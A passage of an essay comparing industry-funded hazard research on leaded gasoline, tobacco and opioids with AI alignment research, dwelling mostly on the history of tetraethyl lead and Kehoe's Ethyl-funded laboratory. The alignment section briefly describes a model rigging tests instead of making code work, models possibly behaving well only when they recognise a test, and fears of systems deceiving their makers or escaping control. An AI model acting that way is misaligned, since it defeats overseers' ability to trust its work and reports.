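# Industry-funded safety science in leaded gasoline, tobacco and prescription opioids, and what AI alignment research shares with it

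## What the three cases are and why AI alignment is compared with them

Industry-funded safety science is research that a product's maker funds into the product's hazards. This is common and often sensible, because makers know their products best, the law sometimes requires them to run the tests, and few others would pay for the research. But in the twentieth century the makers of leaded gasoline, cigarettes and prescription opioids paid for, staffed or steered much of the science that everyone else relied on. For years, and in two of the cases for decades, regulators, doctors and customers accepted that the product was safe or that nobody had proved it dangerous.

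AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The field is much younger and has no such record. It is compared with the three cases because many alignment researchers work for the companies that build and sell the systems.

### The three products

Tetraethyl lead is a gasoline additive that stops engines from knocking, or burning fuel unevenly. Its makers began selling it in 1923. They suspended sales in 1925, after workers at the plants that produced it died of poisoning, and resumed sales in 1926, after a federal review. From then on, the makers and their scientists maintained that the lead in exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public. The foremost of these scientists was the physician Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry built and funded. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998)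 estimates that this position delayed controls for nearly four decades, until the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged it in the mid-1960s. Between 1926 and 1985, American engines burned more than 6 million tons of lead.

Cigarettes were already widely used in the United States when the public learned of the evidence against them. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* ran an article linking them to cancer, and in 1953 researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. In 1954 the tobacco companies responded by creating a committee to fund research on smoking and health and publishing a full-page advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). They argued that the science was unsettled, without needing to persuade anyone that cigarettes were safe. This argument served them for about four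 decades, until lawsuits in the 1990s made their internal papers public. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) points out that the companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease when the campaign began.

Prescription opioids are painkillers that act much as morphine does. From 1980 onward, more American doctors came to believe that patients who took them for pain rarely became addicted. Purdue Pharma relied on that belief to market OxyContin, a slow-release pill launched in 1996. In 2007 an affiliate of the company pleaded guilty to a federal charge of misbranding the drug, but by then the belief had influenced prescribing for years.

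### How researchers judge a hazard

To find out whether something harms people, researchers need to know how much of it people take in, or their exposure, and they need a group to compare the exposed people with. This is fairly easy in a drug trial, where researchers randomly assign some patients to take the drug and others to take a dummy pill, or placebo. The patients on the placebo are the control group.

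A heart drug trial described in Leefmann (2021), *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, shows the value of a control group. The trial began in 1987 and enrolled people who had survived a heart attack. Among 730 patients who took one of two drugs meant to steady the heartbeat, 56 died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 patients on placebo. A doctor who saw only the 56 deaths might have blamed heart disease.

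Researchers cannot randomly assign people to breathe exhaust fumes, so they judge such hazards against a baseline, the level they measure in people or places they believe to be unexposed, and often against a threshold, a level below which they declare the substance harmless. The choice of baseline or threshold can decide whether a substance appears dangerous. In the mid-1960s the air of American cities held about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. Kehoe had estimated from chamber experiments that people could safely breathe about 100 micrograms, a hundred times the level in city air. Patterson estimated that air before industry had held 0.0005 micrograms, which put city air at 2,000 times his baseline. The two men could therefore disagree about the danger while agreeing on how much lead the air held. Kehoe also took the lead he found in ordinary people to be natural and therefore normal.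 Patterson replied that the typical person in a polluted country is not unexposed.

The burden of proof falls on whoever must supply the evidence before anything changes. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sellers of leaded gasoline had no such duty, and Kehoe argued in 1925 that a product so useful should stay on sale until someone demonstrated an actual hazard. Historians call this the Kehoe rule. Nriagu grants that the rule would have led to a wise decision if the hazard had turned out to be negligible. But if the hazard was real, sales would continue during the long time it took to prove it. The industry's control of most of the information would make that time even longer.

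### Fraud, bias and structure

Weatherall and colleagues argue that misleading the public does not require inventing or altering results, and that such fraud is riskier and often less effective than gentler methods. People who hear these stories tend to assume that the companies falsified data. Fraud does happen in science, and companies in these histories certainly hid things they knew.

In a single biased study, by contrast, the data are real, but a choice about what to measure, whom to enrol or how to interpret the data has skewed the result. The heart drugs are an example. Patients who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, which cardiologists associated with sudden death. The makers tested whether their drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the drugs did. Doctors prescribed them widely in the belief that they would save lives, but the tests had not examined whether they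 did. The 1987 trial, which counted deaths, showed that the drugs were killing patients.

The way research is organised can mislead people even when every study is sound and every scientist honest. Someone with an interest in the outcome need only influence which questions get funded, which results reach readers, or which standard everyone follows. In the heart-drug case, according to the philosopher Bennett Holman, whose account Leefmann adopts, the FDA and the drug companies together organised the conference that settled what the trials had to show. Several companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, and he cut short criticism of the idea that suppressing extra heartbeats was enough. After that, a researcher could follow the accepted standard exactly and still help put a lethal drug on the market. The case also shows that putting the burden of proof on manufacturers can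 be insufficient protection, since these manufacturers bore that burden but helped decide what would meet it.

A sponsor, meaning the company or trade body that pays for research on its own product, can also exploit chance results. Suppose that an old treatment works for 50 patients in 100 and a new one for 55, and that many teams each try the new one on ten patients. By luck alone, about one team in four will see it work for fewer than five. A sponsor that sells the old treatment can send doctors only those reports, all of them accurate, and leave out the rest. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. In their computer simulations, under many conditions, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers who heard from a propagandist became nearly certain of the falsehood. A simulation cannot establish that this is what happened with cigarettes, but it does show that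 selective sharing can mislead people who weigh evidence rationally.

Sponsors can also select which scientists to fund. Researchers disagree in good faith about methods, and some methods happen to give answers that a sponsor likes. If the sponsor funds the people who already use those methods, without interfering in their work, they publish more, get better jobs and train more students, and their methods spread. Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry money can bias a whole research community this way without corrupting any individual scientist.

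Peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal prints it, offers limited help here. A reviewer may catch a flaw in the paper but cannot see the trials that nobody published or the questions that nobody funded. The best measurements of what reviewers miss come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and four colleagues, was published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reached favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The sponsored studies did no worse on most of the standard checks for poor method, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives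 the treatment.

Some of that gap may be innocent, since a company has reason to fund trials of drugs it already expects to work. But this doesn't explain why the review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) uses the term "epistemic corruption" for a system of knowledge that no longer supplies the trustworthy knowledge people expect of it. The history of lead, tobacco and opioids includes deceit, but the problems were mainly structural, and structural problems could recur among people who have no wish to deceive anyone.

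### Reassurance and doubt

The three industries wanted different things from science. The makers of lead additives and opioids needed experts to agree that their products were safe enough to keep selling, which later sections call a reassuring consensus. The cigarette companies, once the evidence had turned against them, needed experts to appear to disagree. Doubt costs less to fund because a few dissenters can supply it, while reassurance requires most of a profession, or at least the part of it that regulators consult.

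Leefmann, again following Holman, calls the reassuring kind manufactured certainty, the impression that experts have settled a question they still dispute. The more familiar term is manufactured doubt, which Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, define as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for money. They count the opioid makers among the manufacturers of doubt. That is defensible, since saying that addiction is rare also casts doubt on the evidence that it is common. But the label obscures the fact that doctors encountered the claim as accepted medical knowledge, not as one side of a controversy.

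The case of leaded gasoline shows how easily reassurance and doubt can be combined. In 1975 an industry advocate wrote that lead in gasoline was safe according to current measurements. He also admitted ignorance about effects that nobody could yet measure, and called this a reason for more research but not for strict limits. A company can therefore offer reassurance while experts accept it, and appeal to doubt when they no longer do.

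The difference matters to outsiders because people who see scientists disagree in public can ask who pays them. A false consensus gives no such warning, because sensible laypeople look for agreement among experts.

### The comparison with AI alignment

In a small example of misalignment, a user asks a model to write a program that passes certain tests, and the model rigs the tests instead of making the program work. Alignment researchers try to detect such behaviour, train it out, and make sure it doesn't return as systems grow more capable. The worst outcomes they worry about involve systems more capable than people, which might deceive their makers or escape their control.

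For most of the 2010s, many people in the field thought humanity might have to solve alignment on the first attempt or not at all. Some are now less worried. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a major AI developer, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been so optimistic.

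None of this amounts to a consensus that the problem is solved, and Leike states in his title that it is not. He thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce, and that aligning systems beyond human understanding remains unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is a public version of a document that its author wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. OpenAI, another leading developer, says it will continue to seek technical solutions.

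The worry is that someone will have to judge whether alignment has gone far enough for a powerful system to be released, and a yes would be worth a great deal to the company that built it. Such companies employ many of the people best placed to judge and own many of the tools they would use. The measure Leike trusts most is an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result, though he calls it very imperfect. His team also examined the inner workings of Anthropic's models to check whether they behaved well only because they recognised a test, but he says he cannot speak for other companies' models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern across digital technology, including AI, where the industry that might face regulation controls the data regulators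 would need and is a major source of research funding.

However, funding alone doesn't explain the opinions of the people quoted above. Garriga-Alonso had worked at independent safety organisations and Dalrymple works for a public agency, yet they are among the most reassured, while some of the plainest warnings come from inside Anthropic. The comparison itself can also mislead, because revulsion at cigarette makers is not evidence about anyone else. Abdalla and Abdalla, who compared technology companies' funding of universities with tobacco companies', say they chose tobacco partly because it provokes revulsion. They add that they cannot prove that technology companies intend to distort research.

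We therefore need to ask separately which features of the lead, tobacco and opioid cases let the reassurance, or the doubt, last as long as it did, and which of those features alignment research shares. Both answers have to allow for how people choose such cases. Goldberg and Vandenberg listed 28 tactics used by five industries and organisations and found that all five shared five tactics, including recruiting reputable experts to defend the product. But they had chosen those industries and organisations for the damage they did. Companies with harmless products also recruit reputable experts, and we cannot tell from three disasters how often a sponsor's assurance turns out to be true.

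## 1921 to 1926: leaded gasoline passes its first safety review

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at the General Motors (GM) research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead stopped a gallon of gasoline from knocking. An engine gets more work from its fuel if it compresses the fuel and air more before the spark, but ordinary gasoline knocked at high compression. Charles Kettering, who directed the research, later said the cars of the day used only about 5 per cent of the energy in gasoline.

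The additive also cost only about a penny per gallon of gasoline treated, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). In 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM contracted with Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont, a chemical company with which it shared directors, to produce the additive. Leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923, and in 1924 the partners set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market it. They sold it as "Ethyl", and a 1927 magazine advertisement did not mention lead.

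### The warnings and the Bureau of Mines contracts

In October 1922, before leaded gasoline first went on sale, a chemistry professor named William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He reported that early production had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning, and he expected lead dust from exhaust to hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He advised the Service to rely on the industry for data.

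*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) follows the next events through government correspondence. In December 1922 Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered how leaded gasoline would affect public health. Midgley replied that the companies had given the question very serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Sales began a month later.

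GM and DuPont recognised that few people would trust a study they ran themselves, and the Public Health Service had no money for one. So GM turned to another federal agency, the Bureau of Mines, and they signed an agreement in September 1923. GM would pay for the study, and the Bureau would supply the laboratory and the authority of the US government. GM also asked the Bureau to withhold its usual progress reports because newspapers might print "scare headlines". The Bureau remained fairly free to publish its final conclusions.

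Its staff soon began avoiding the word "lead" even in letters to each other. When the chief chemist objected to using GM's trade name instead, the superintendent in charge of the work explained that letters sometimes leaked to newspapers and that the word "lead" tended to prejudice people.

In June 1924 GM added a term requiring the Bureau to submit all manuscripts to the company "for comment and criticism" before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau agreed. This gave the company paying for the study a veto over what the government could publish about its product.

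Rosner and Markowitz cite no case in which Ethyl used the veto to remove a finding. But a reader who knew of the veto could not tell whether the Bureau had published a favourable result because the product was safe or because only favourable results could appear. Although the company had asked the Bureau to stay silent, a GM research director told the American Medical Association in July 1924, more than three months before the Bureau published anything, that the results would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

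GM had also approached Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on exhaust gas, but he declined because he wanted more freedom than the "subordinate relations" GM offered.

### The deaths at the plants

Tetraethyl lead severely poisoned 40 of the 49 men in the unit that made it at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. Five died between 26 and 30 October 1924, and the other 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard".

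Death counts differ between sources. For Bayway, Rosner and Markowitz give the figures above, while Kovarik reports seven dead and 33 in hospital. For DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey, the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour organisation, counted four deaths, the *New York Times* eight and Kovarik ten. At least two more men died at Dayton. A speaker at the 1925 conference put the total at 11 dead and 149 poisoned. The companies' secrecy probably explains some of the differences. The editor of a local newspaper near Deepwater said that DuPont suppressed news about the lead plant, and New Jersey's labour commissioner said that nobody had told him the Bayway workers were in danger.

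Midgley blamed the workers, saying they had ignored instructions. At a press conference he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead and said he could do so every day without risk. About a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

The companies now had to persuade the public that the danger was limited to the factories. The distinction was reasonable, since the workers had handled a concentrated liquid and drivers would burn a very dilute one. But the deaths could not show whether the dilute form was safe, and the only government evidence on that question came from the study that GM and Ethyl had paid for.

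The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary report on 31 October, the day after the fifth death. Its researchers had exposed animals to exhaust from an engine burning leaded gasoline and found no sign of lead poisoning. They called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading US authority on lead, noted that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. This was a serious gap, because dust was what Clark had feared. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the Bureau that its report was inadequate. Hamilton asked for an investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion".

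Some of the support for the report was less independent than it looked. Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist in Ohio's health department, advised the Workers' Health Bureau while also consulting for Ethyl. He secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government official who had led the study, to help the government prepare replies. He also wrote an editorial on the safety of leaded gasoline for the *American Journal of Public Health*, which printed it unsigned, so readers could not tell that it came from an Ethyl consultant.

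New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded gasoline. By early May 1925 the New York newspaper The World was reporting critics' complaints about influence over the original tests. On 5 May the makers stopped distributing the additive. Rosner and Markowitz place this decision at the end of the Surgeon General's conference, but the Public Health Service's account dates it 15 days earlier. The companies had therefore already withdrawn the product by choice when they came to the conference, a move Nriagu calls a masterful public relations exercise.

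### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming opened the conference by reminding attendees that it was not a legal hearing. No federal law let the Public Health Service control interstate sales of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) also record Hubert Work, the cabinet secretary who had overseen the Bureau of Mines, saying that people had accepted the Bureau's October statement as final when it was "really a progress report".

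Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, argued that the health question could not be separated from the economic one. He said civilisation depended on motors and oil, and called a substance that saved petroleum an "apparent gift of God". Midgley said careful discipline would protect the workers, and had earlier told a newspaper that a man who spilled the liquid on himself lost his job.

The unions and the Workers' Health Bureau objected to penalising workers for being poisoned. A. L. Berres of the American Federation of Labor said his organisation opposed the use of tetraethyl lead. Hamilton thought the danger to the public more important than the danger in the factories, because an employer could control conditions in a factory but nobody could control them across a whole country. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal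 use before the public or the government noticed.

Most of the public health officials took neither side. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that city statistics gave a health commissioner no grounds for stopping sales, but he wanted further tests. Hayhurst argued that if there were any poisonings, some should have come to light in 27 months of sales. But Henderson had predicted a slow illness that would be hard to recognise, so the lack of obvious cases was weak evidence against his prediction.

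Some of the experts were more worried in private. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote to a federal official nine days before the conference that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". He asked the official to keep his remarks confidential. Hayhurst conceded in another letter that it would be ideal to keep lead away from the public, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

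### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe was then a 31-year-old consultant to Ethyl, hired by Kettering a year earlier to study the hazards at the plants. He promised the critics that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone could show "that an actual hazard exists" from handling leaded gasoline or from exhaust. Until then, he said, a material so important for saving fuel should not be discarded "on the basis of opinion". Howard added that only proof should stop the development.

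Nriagu quotes the historian Alan Loeb's observation that "both possible outcomes accommodated Ethyl". If leaded gasoline proved harmless, Ethyl would look responsible for having offered to stop. If it proved harmful, the delay would have harmed the people breathing the exhaust, while each year of delay would have been worth about $36 million to the companies, by Midgley's 1923 estimate.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because Kehoe was describing his impression of the company's attitude and nobody could enforce it. He did not say how much evidence would count as showing a hazard, or who would judge it. Most of the data at the conference had come from the industry or from the Bureau of Mines study the industry had sponsored. If the illness took years to appear, the evidence could come only from exposing many people for years, which meant selling the product.

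The opposing rule was also flawed, because no study can conclusively show that a substance harms nobody. M. DeM. Touart was medical director of a New York hospital that had treated 39 patients after the Bayway disaster. He had found lead in the stools of some who showed no symptoms, and he thought that Ethyl should withhold the product "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Hayhurst pointed out that the same reasoning would forbid gasoline itself.

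The conference was therefore choosing who should bear the risk while the facts were unknown. That choice ought to depend partly on how hard a mistake would be to reverse. Henderson's prediction mattered because a mistake discovered after every car and filling station had come to depend on lead would be very hard to undo. The choice should also depend on what society would lose by waiting, which depended on whether anything else could stop engines from knocking.

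### The alternatives the companies denied

In April 1925 Midgley told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could produce these results. Kettering was more careful at the conference, acknowledging that alcohols and some other fuels could run at high compression without knocking, but he said that the great volume of ordinary gasoline could not. According to Kovarik, nobody asked him why the industry could not mix those fuels with gasoline.

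Both men knew that it could. Midgley had written in a 1922 paper that alcohol and benzene had been known for some time to reduce knocking, and that alcohol was used extensively as a motor fuel abroad. That May he told Kettering in a memo that alcohol was "the fuel of the future". Gasoline blended with 10 to 20 per cent ethanol, or ordinary alcohol, prevented knocking as well as lead did. A week before the conference, the US Commerce Department published a report showing that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol fuel. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that blends of benzene were "equal or superior" to Standard's leaded gasoline in preventing knock.

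Hamilton said much the same to Kettering during a break in the conference. A GM researcher who was present recalled her telling him that thousands of things were better than lead. Kettering offered her twice her salary to name one, and she replied that she wouldn't work for him. The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have found safer additives, but decided that this was outside the conference's scope. The conference closed after one day, although some had expected it to last four or five.

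Kovarik's documents show that lead did have alternatives, and that the men who denied it had reason to know so. They do not show that ethanol or benzene could have supplied the whole American market at the same price. A carmaker's letter to a member of the Surgeon General's committee that year put the cost of alcohol at 10 to 20 cents a gallon. The alcohol in a gallon of 10 per cent blend would then have cost 1 to 2 cents, before allowing for the gasoline it replaced, so the difference in price from leaded gasoline may have been small. But distillers would have had to produce enormous quantities of alcohol. The conference could have examined cost and supply if the companies had described the alternatives honestly. Kehoe argued for keeping lead on sale because it was important, and denying the alternatives made it seem more important than it was.

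### The committee's study

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, who were to use only public funds and report by 1 January 1926 if possible. The funding condition was a gain for the critics, who had objected to the private funding of the Bureau of Mines study.

The committee first met in June 1925 and signed its report in January 1926. It decided that only the experience of people who had used leaded gasoline could settle the question. Such people were available in southwestern Ohio, where stocks of the additive were still in use. Public Health Service doctors examined 252 men in five groups.

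| Group | Men | Who they were | Exposure | What the doctors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Dayton city employees who drove for work | Gasoline without lead | Small amounts of lead in stools |
| B | 77 | Drivers for a Dayton utility company | Leaded gasoline, used there since July 1923 | Practically the same as group A |
| C | 21 | Garage workers and gasoline handlers | Gasoline without lead | Slightly more lead than the drivers |
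| D | 57 | Garage workers and gasoline handlers | Leaded gasoline | More lead than group C, but no definite poisoning |
| E | 61 | Workers in two plants with dangerous lead dust | Industrial lead | 14 cases of poisoning, half of them slight |

The doctors measured the lead in the men's stools and counted stippled cells, red blood cells with dark specks, which can be a sign that the body has absorbed lead. They also tested the strength of the forearm muscles, which lead can weaken. Four physicians examined each man. Only the first, who took the work history, knew the man's group; the others saw a number drawn from a random list. Group E, whose men worked in lead dust, served as a check on the methods. If the doctors had found no poisoning in that group, finding none among the drivers would have been weak evidence that the drivers were not poisoned.

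The study, reported in the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), was careful, but its main weakness was that it could not detect the harm the critics feared. All the subjects were adult men, with a median exposure of about two years. Leaded gasoline had never made up more than 5 per cent of the gasoline sold in either Dayton or Cincinnati, so the study could not show what city air would be like if every car burned it. Groups B and D together had only 134 men. Even if leaded gasoline had poisoned one in 50 such men, a group of that size would have had about one chance in 15 of containing no cases.

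The finding of no cases also depended on one judgement, about a man in group D who filled cars at night in a poorly ventilated garage. He probably had the heaviest exposure of anyone in the gasoline groups. He had felt drowsy for four months, and his arm muscles had twitched for about a year. Twelve days before his examination, a hose had splashed at least two quarts of leaded gasoline over him. The investigators saw no evidence that lead had caused his symptoms.

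The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline of the tested strength, provided that states regulated it properly. It warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied. With longer exposure, even the slight storage of lead it had seen in garage workers might lead to recognisable poisoning or to less obvious chronic disease. The members wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Congress to pay for more research under the Surgeon General.

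The committee had even less evidence about the general public's exposure. The investigators had measured lead in the air and dust of garages and of a plant with a known lead hazard, but not in city streets. Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist on the committee, made what he called a very tentative estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. He relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which most of the lead did not turn up in the exhaust. The laboratory concluded that 70 per cent of the lead must have stayed in the engine and that half of the rest had gone into the oil.

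An engine cannot keep storing lead at that rate. A car that burned 500 gallons a year would accumulate roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram of lead in its engine every year. Some lead builds up in a new engine, but most of what goes in must eventually come out, and a short test would miss this. The city air of the mid-1960s held about 50 times as much lead as Hunt had estimated, though his error explains only part of that gap, much of which reflects the growth in traffic and the spread of leaded gasoline. Kovarik calls the miscalculation deliberate and argues that Ethyl's chemist must have known better. His evidence shows that the assumption was implausible, but not that anyone intended to mislead. Either way, the committee had taken its estimate of the public's exposure from the company whose product it was judging.

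### From public money to industry money

A second public conference unanimously adopted the committee's report in January 1926, and sales resumed. The Public Health Service drafted regulations for the states requiring warning signs at pumps, better ventilation in garages and regular medical checks for the men who made the additive. Under the draft, the distributor also had to choose at least 40 of the men who mixed the additive into gasoline, examine them regularly and report the results to the Surgeon General. The companies voluntarily adopted the safety measures for their workers. No regulation called for monitoring lead in the public.

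The Public Health Service refused to pay for the further research. Kehoe later explained the decision by saying that the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, so the studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the Service's supervision. But the committee had concluded that the government should pay for a longer study because its own, which found no immediate danger, had been short.

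Kehoe carried out the next study himself, for Ethyl, and in 1928 reported finding no evidence of a hazard to the public. At the conference, he had insisted that leaded gasoline should be taken off the market only on the basis of facts. His laboratory produced most of the evidence on its safety for the next four decades.

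## 1926 to 1965: one company-funded laboratory supplies the science of lead

Late in 1925 Robert Kehoe moved his research on tetraethyl lead from Dayton to the medical school of the University of Cincinnati, where he taught physiology. In the late 1920s his group had 11 members and a few rooms. Then Ethyl, DuPont and the refrigerator maker Frigidaire gave the university $130,000 to build and equip a laboratory for the group. It opened in December 1930 as the Kettering Laboratory of Applied Physiology, named after the GM research director who had hired Kehoe. Irene Campbell, a staff member, wrote in *The House That Robert A. Kehoe Built* (1966) that by 1965 nearly 150 people worked there and the laboratory had served more than 100 industries and government agencies.

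Kehoe directed the laboratory until he retired in the mid-1960s. He was also a professor at the medical school and, from 1925, the medical director of Ethyl. The university paid him one dollar a year and, as Nriagu reports, the lead industry paid the rest of his salary. Ethyl had wanted him full-time, but he insisted on staying in academic medicine. William Ashe, a former colleague who wrote a companion tribute, thought Kehoe could have become a millionaire many times over if he had accepted.

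Ashe offered this as evidence of good character, and it probably is. But the university post also made Kehoe more valuable to the companies. Ashe recalled that unions and many courts considered research from a company's own laboratory biased, but not research from Kettering. Some companies that had taken their work elsewhere had to ask Kehoe to do it again. GM had gone to the Bureau of Mines in 1923 for the authority of a third party, and from 1930 Ethyl could get that authority from a laboratory it had helped to build.

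Kehoe also held office in most of the bodies that set standards for his profession. He sat on the American Medical Association's Council on Industrial Health from 1946 to 1957, and he served as president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association and of the American Academy of Occupational Medicine, which he had helped to found. In 1947 he and Ashe started a graduate institute for physicians who wanted to work in industry, the second full-time course of its kind in the country. Of the 86 physicians trained there by 1965, 38 worked for companies, 27 for governments, 13 in private practice and 8 as teachers. Many of the people who would later judge hazards for a company or a health department had therefore learned to do so from Kehoe.

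### Who paid, and for what

In April 1947 Kehoe asked executives at Ethyl, his sponsor, to help him double the size of the laboratory building. His memorandum to them, the University of Cincinnati's *The Extension of the Facilities of the Kettering Laboratory of Applied Physiology*, was franker than what he said in public.

Between 1925 and 1946 the laboratory spent about $1.4 million on experiments. By Kehoe's account, Ethyl paid about three-quarters of this, or roughly $1.07 million. Ethyl's annual payments rose from under $20,000 in the late 1920s to about $88,000 in 1946, but its annual share fell to 52 per cent as the laboratory took on other clients, including Monsanto, Dow, the lead producer Eagle-Picher and several branches of the federal government.

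Besides research, Ethyl's money paid for the laboratory to test the blood, urine and stools of workers at Ethyl's plant in Baton Rouge, and to test people who complained that leaded gasoline had injured them. Ethyl's medical department had its offices in the laboratory's building. Kehoe wrote that he had sometimes considered separating the two, but had concluded that serious criticism of the arrangement would probably come from malice, so there was no point in trying to avoid it.

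He also told Ethyl that the "needs and interests" of the industries served largely determined the laboratory's work. In context, Kehoe was explaining that he would not charge clients extra to build up a fund, and that until the laboratory had independent money, it should live on what its sponsors chose to pay for. He was not offering to supply the answers that sponsors wanted. But a laboratory that lets its sponsors choose the questions can leave an important one unasked for decades, even if it answers the others honestly.

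### Lead in everybody

Kehoe's case for leaded gasoline rested on four claims, which Kovarik lists: people naturally absorb lead, the body has ways of coping with it, lead does no harm below a certain threshold, and the public's exposure is far below that threshold. The last two, if true, would be enough to make the product safe. The first two made the others easier to believe. Kehoe liked to say that lead in the body went back to Adam, and a substance people had always carried sounded much less alarming than an industrial poison.

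Kehoe first found lead in supposedly unexposed people at the Dayton plant, where he measured it in the men who handled tetraethyl lead and, for comparison, in men who did not. Both groups had lead in them, and he concluded that it was a normal constituent of the human body. Needleman (1998) objects in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the comparison group also worked in a lead plant. Needleman, a paediatrician, was not a neutral judge, because his own work on children helped to overturn Kehoe's position, but anyone can check his reasoning on this point.

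When critics raised the objection, Kehoe rightly looked for people who were less exposed. Around 1930 he went to a farming village in Mexico, far from any lead plant, and measured the lead in the soil, water, food and tableware and in the villagers' blood, urine and stools. He found lead in the villagers too, and took this as proof that lead in the body was natural. But they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe knew because he had tested it. Needleman writes that he dismissed the finding offhandedly.

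Another problem was harder for Kehoe to see. The chemicals, instruments and air in his laboratory all contained lead, which added to the reading for every sample. This kind of error distorts low readings proportionally more than high ones. If the laboratory adds 10 units to every reading, true values of 1 and 20 become 11 and 30, and a twentyfold gap shrinks to less than threefold.

A control group that has also been exposed to lead can hide an illness, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people with no lead in their blood have persistent headaches, and that each microgram of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) adds half a case per 100. Mechanics with 30 µg/dL will then have 20 cases per 100, 15 of them caused by lead. A researcher compares 200 of these mechanics with 200 clerks from the same plant, who he believes are unexposed but who carry 24 µg/dL. He finds 40 cases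 among the mechanics and 34 among the clerks. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so he reports in good faith that he found no effect. If he had compared the mechanics with 200 people who had no lead in their blood, he would have found 40 cases against 10.

The clerks would also change what the researcher considered normal. A mechanic at 30 µg/dL looks only slightly unusual beside a "normal" 24. If the researcher then tested a clerk with headaches, he would rule out lead because he considered the clerk's level normal.

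Scientists still disagree about how much lead people had in their blood before industry. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025) estimates 0.016 µg/dL, while *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure* (2022) estimates 2 µg/dL, more than a hundred times as much. American adults averaged 13.1 µg/dL in the late 1970s, more than six times even the higher estimate. Kehoe was right that people have always had some lead in them, but he mistook the amount he found in his contemporaries for the natural amount.

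### Lead in and lead out

To find out how the body handles lead, Kehoe gave volunteers measured amounts to eat or breathe, in some cases for years, and compared the amount they took in with the amount that left their bodies. He concluded that in most instances the two came into balance, with people who took in more lead also getting rid of more.

The idea was older than the experiments. Frank Howard, who had spoken for Ethyl at the 1925 conference, recalled in an oral history that Thomas Midgley, the additive's inventor, had pointed out from the outset that everybody took in lead and passed it out again. Howard said the facts had seemed simple and obvious enough at the time to settle the problem. The idea could still be true, and Kehoe's measurements may well have been accurate, but a balance between the lead people take in and the lead they pass out can show only so much.

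In a bath with the tap running and the plug out, the water rises until it drains as fast as it arrives, and then the level holds steady. If someone opens the tap further, the water rises again and settles at a higher level. Inflow equals outflow at both levels, but the bath holds more water at the higher one.

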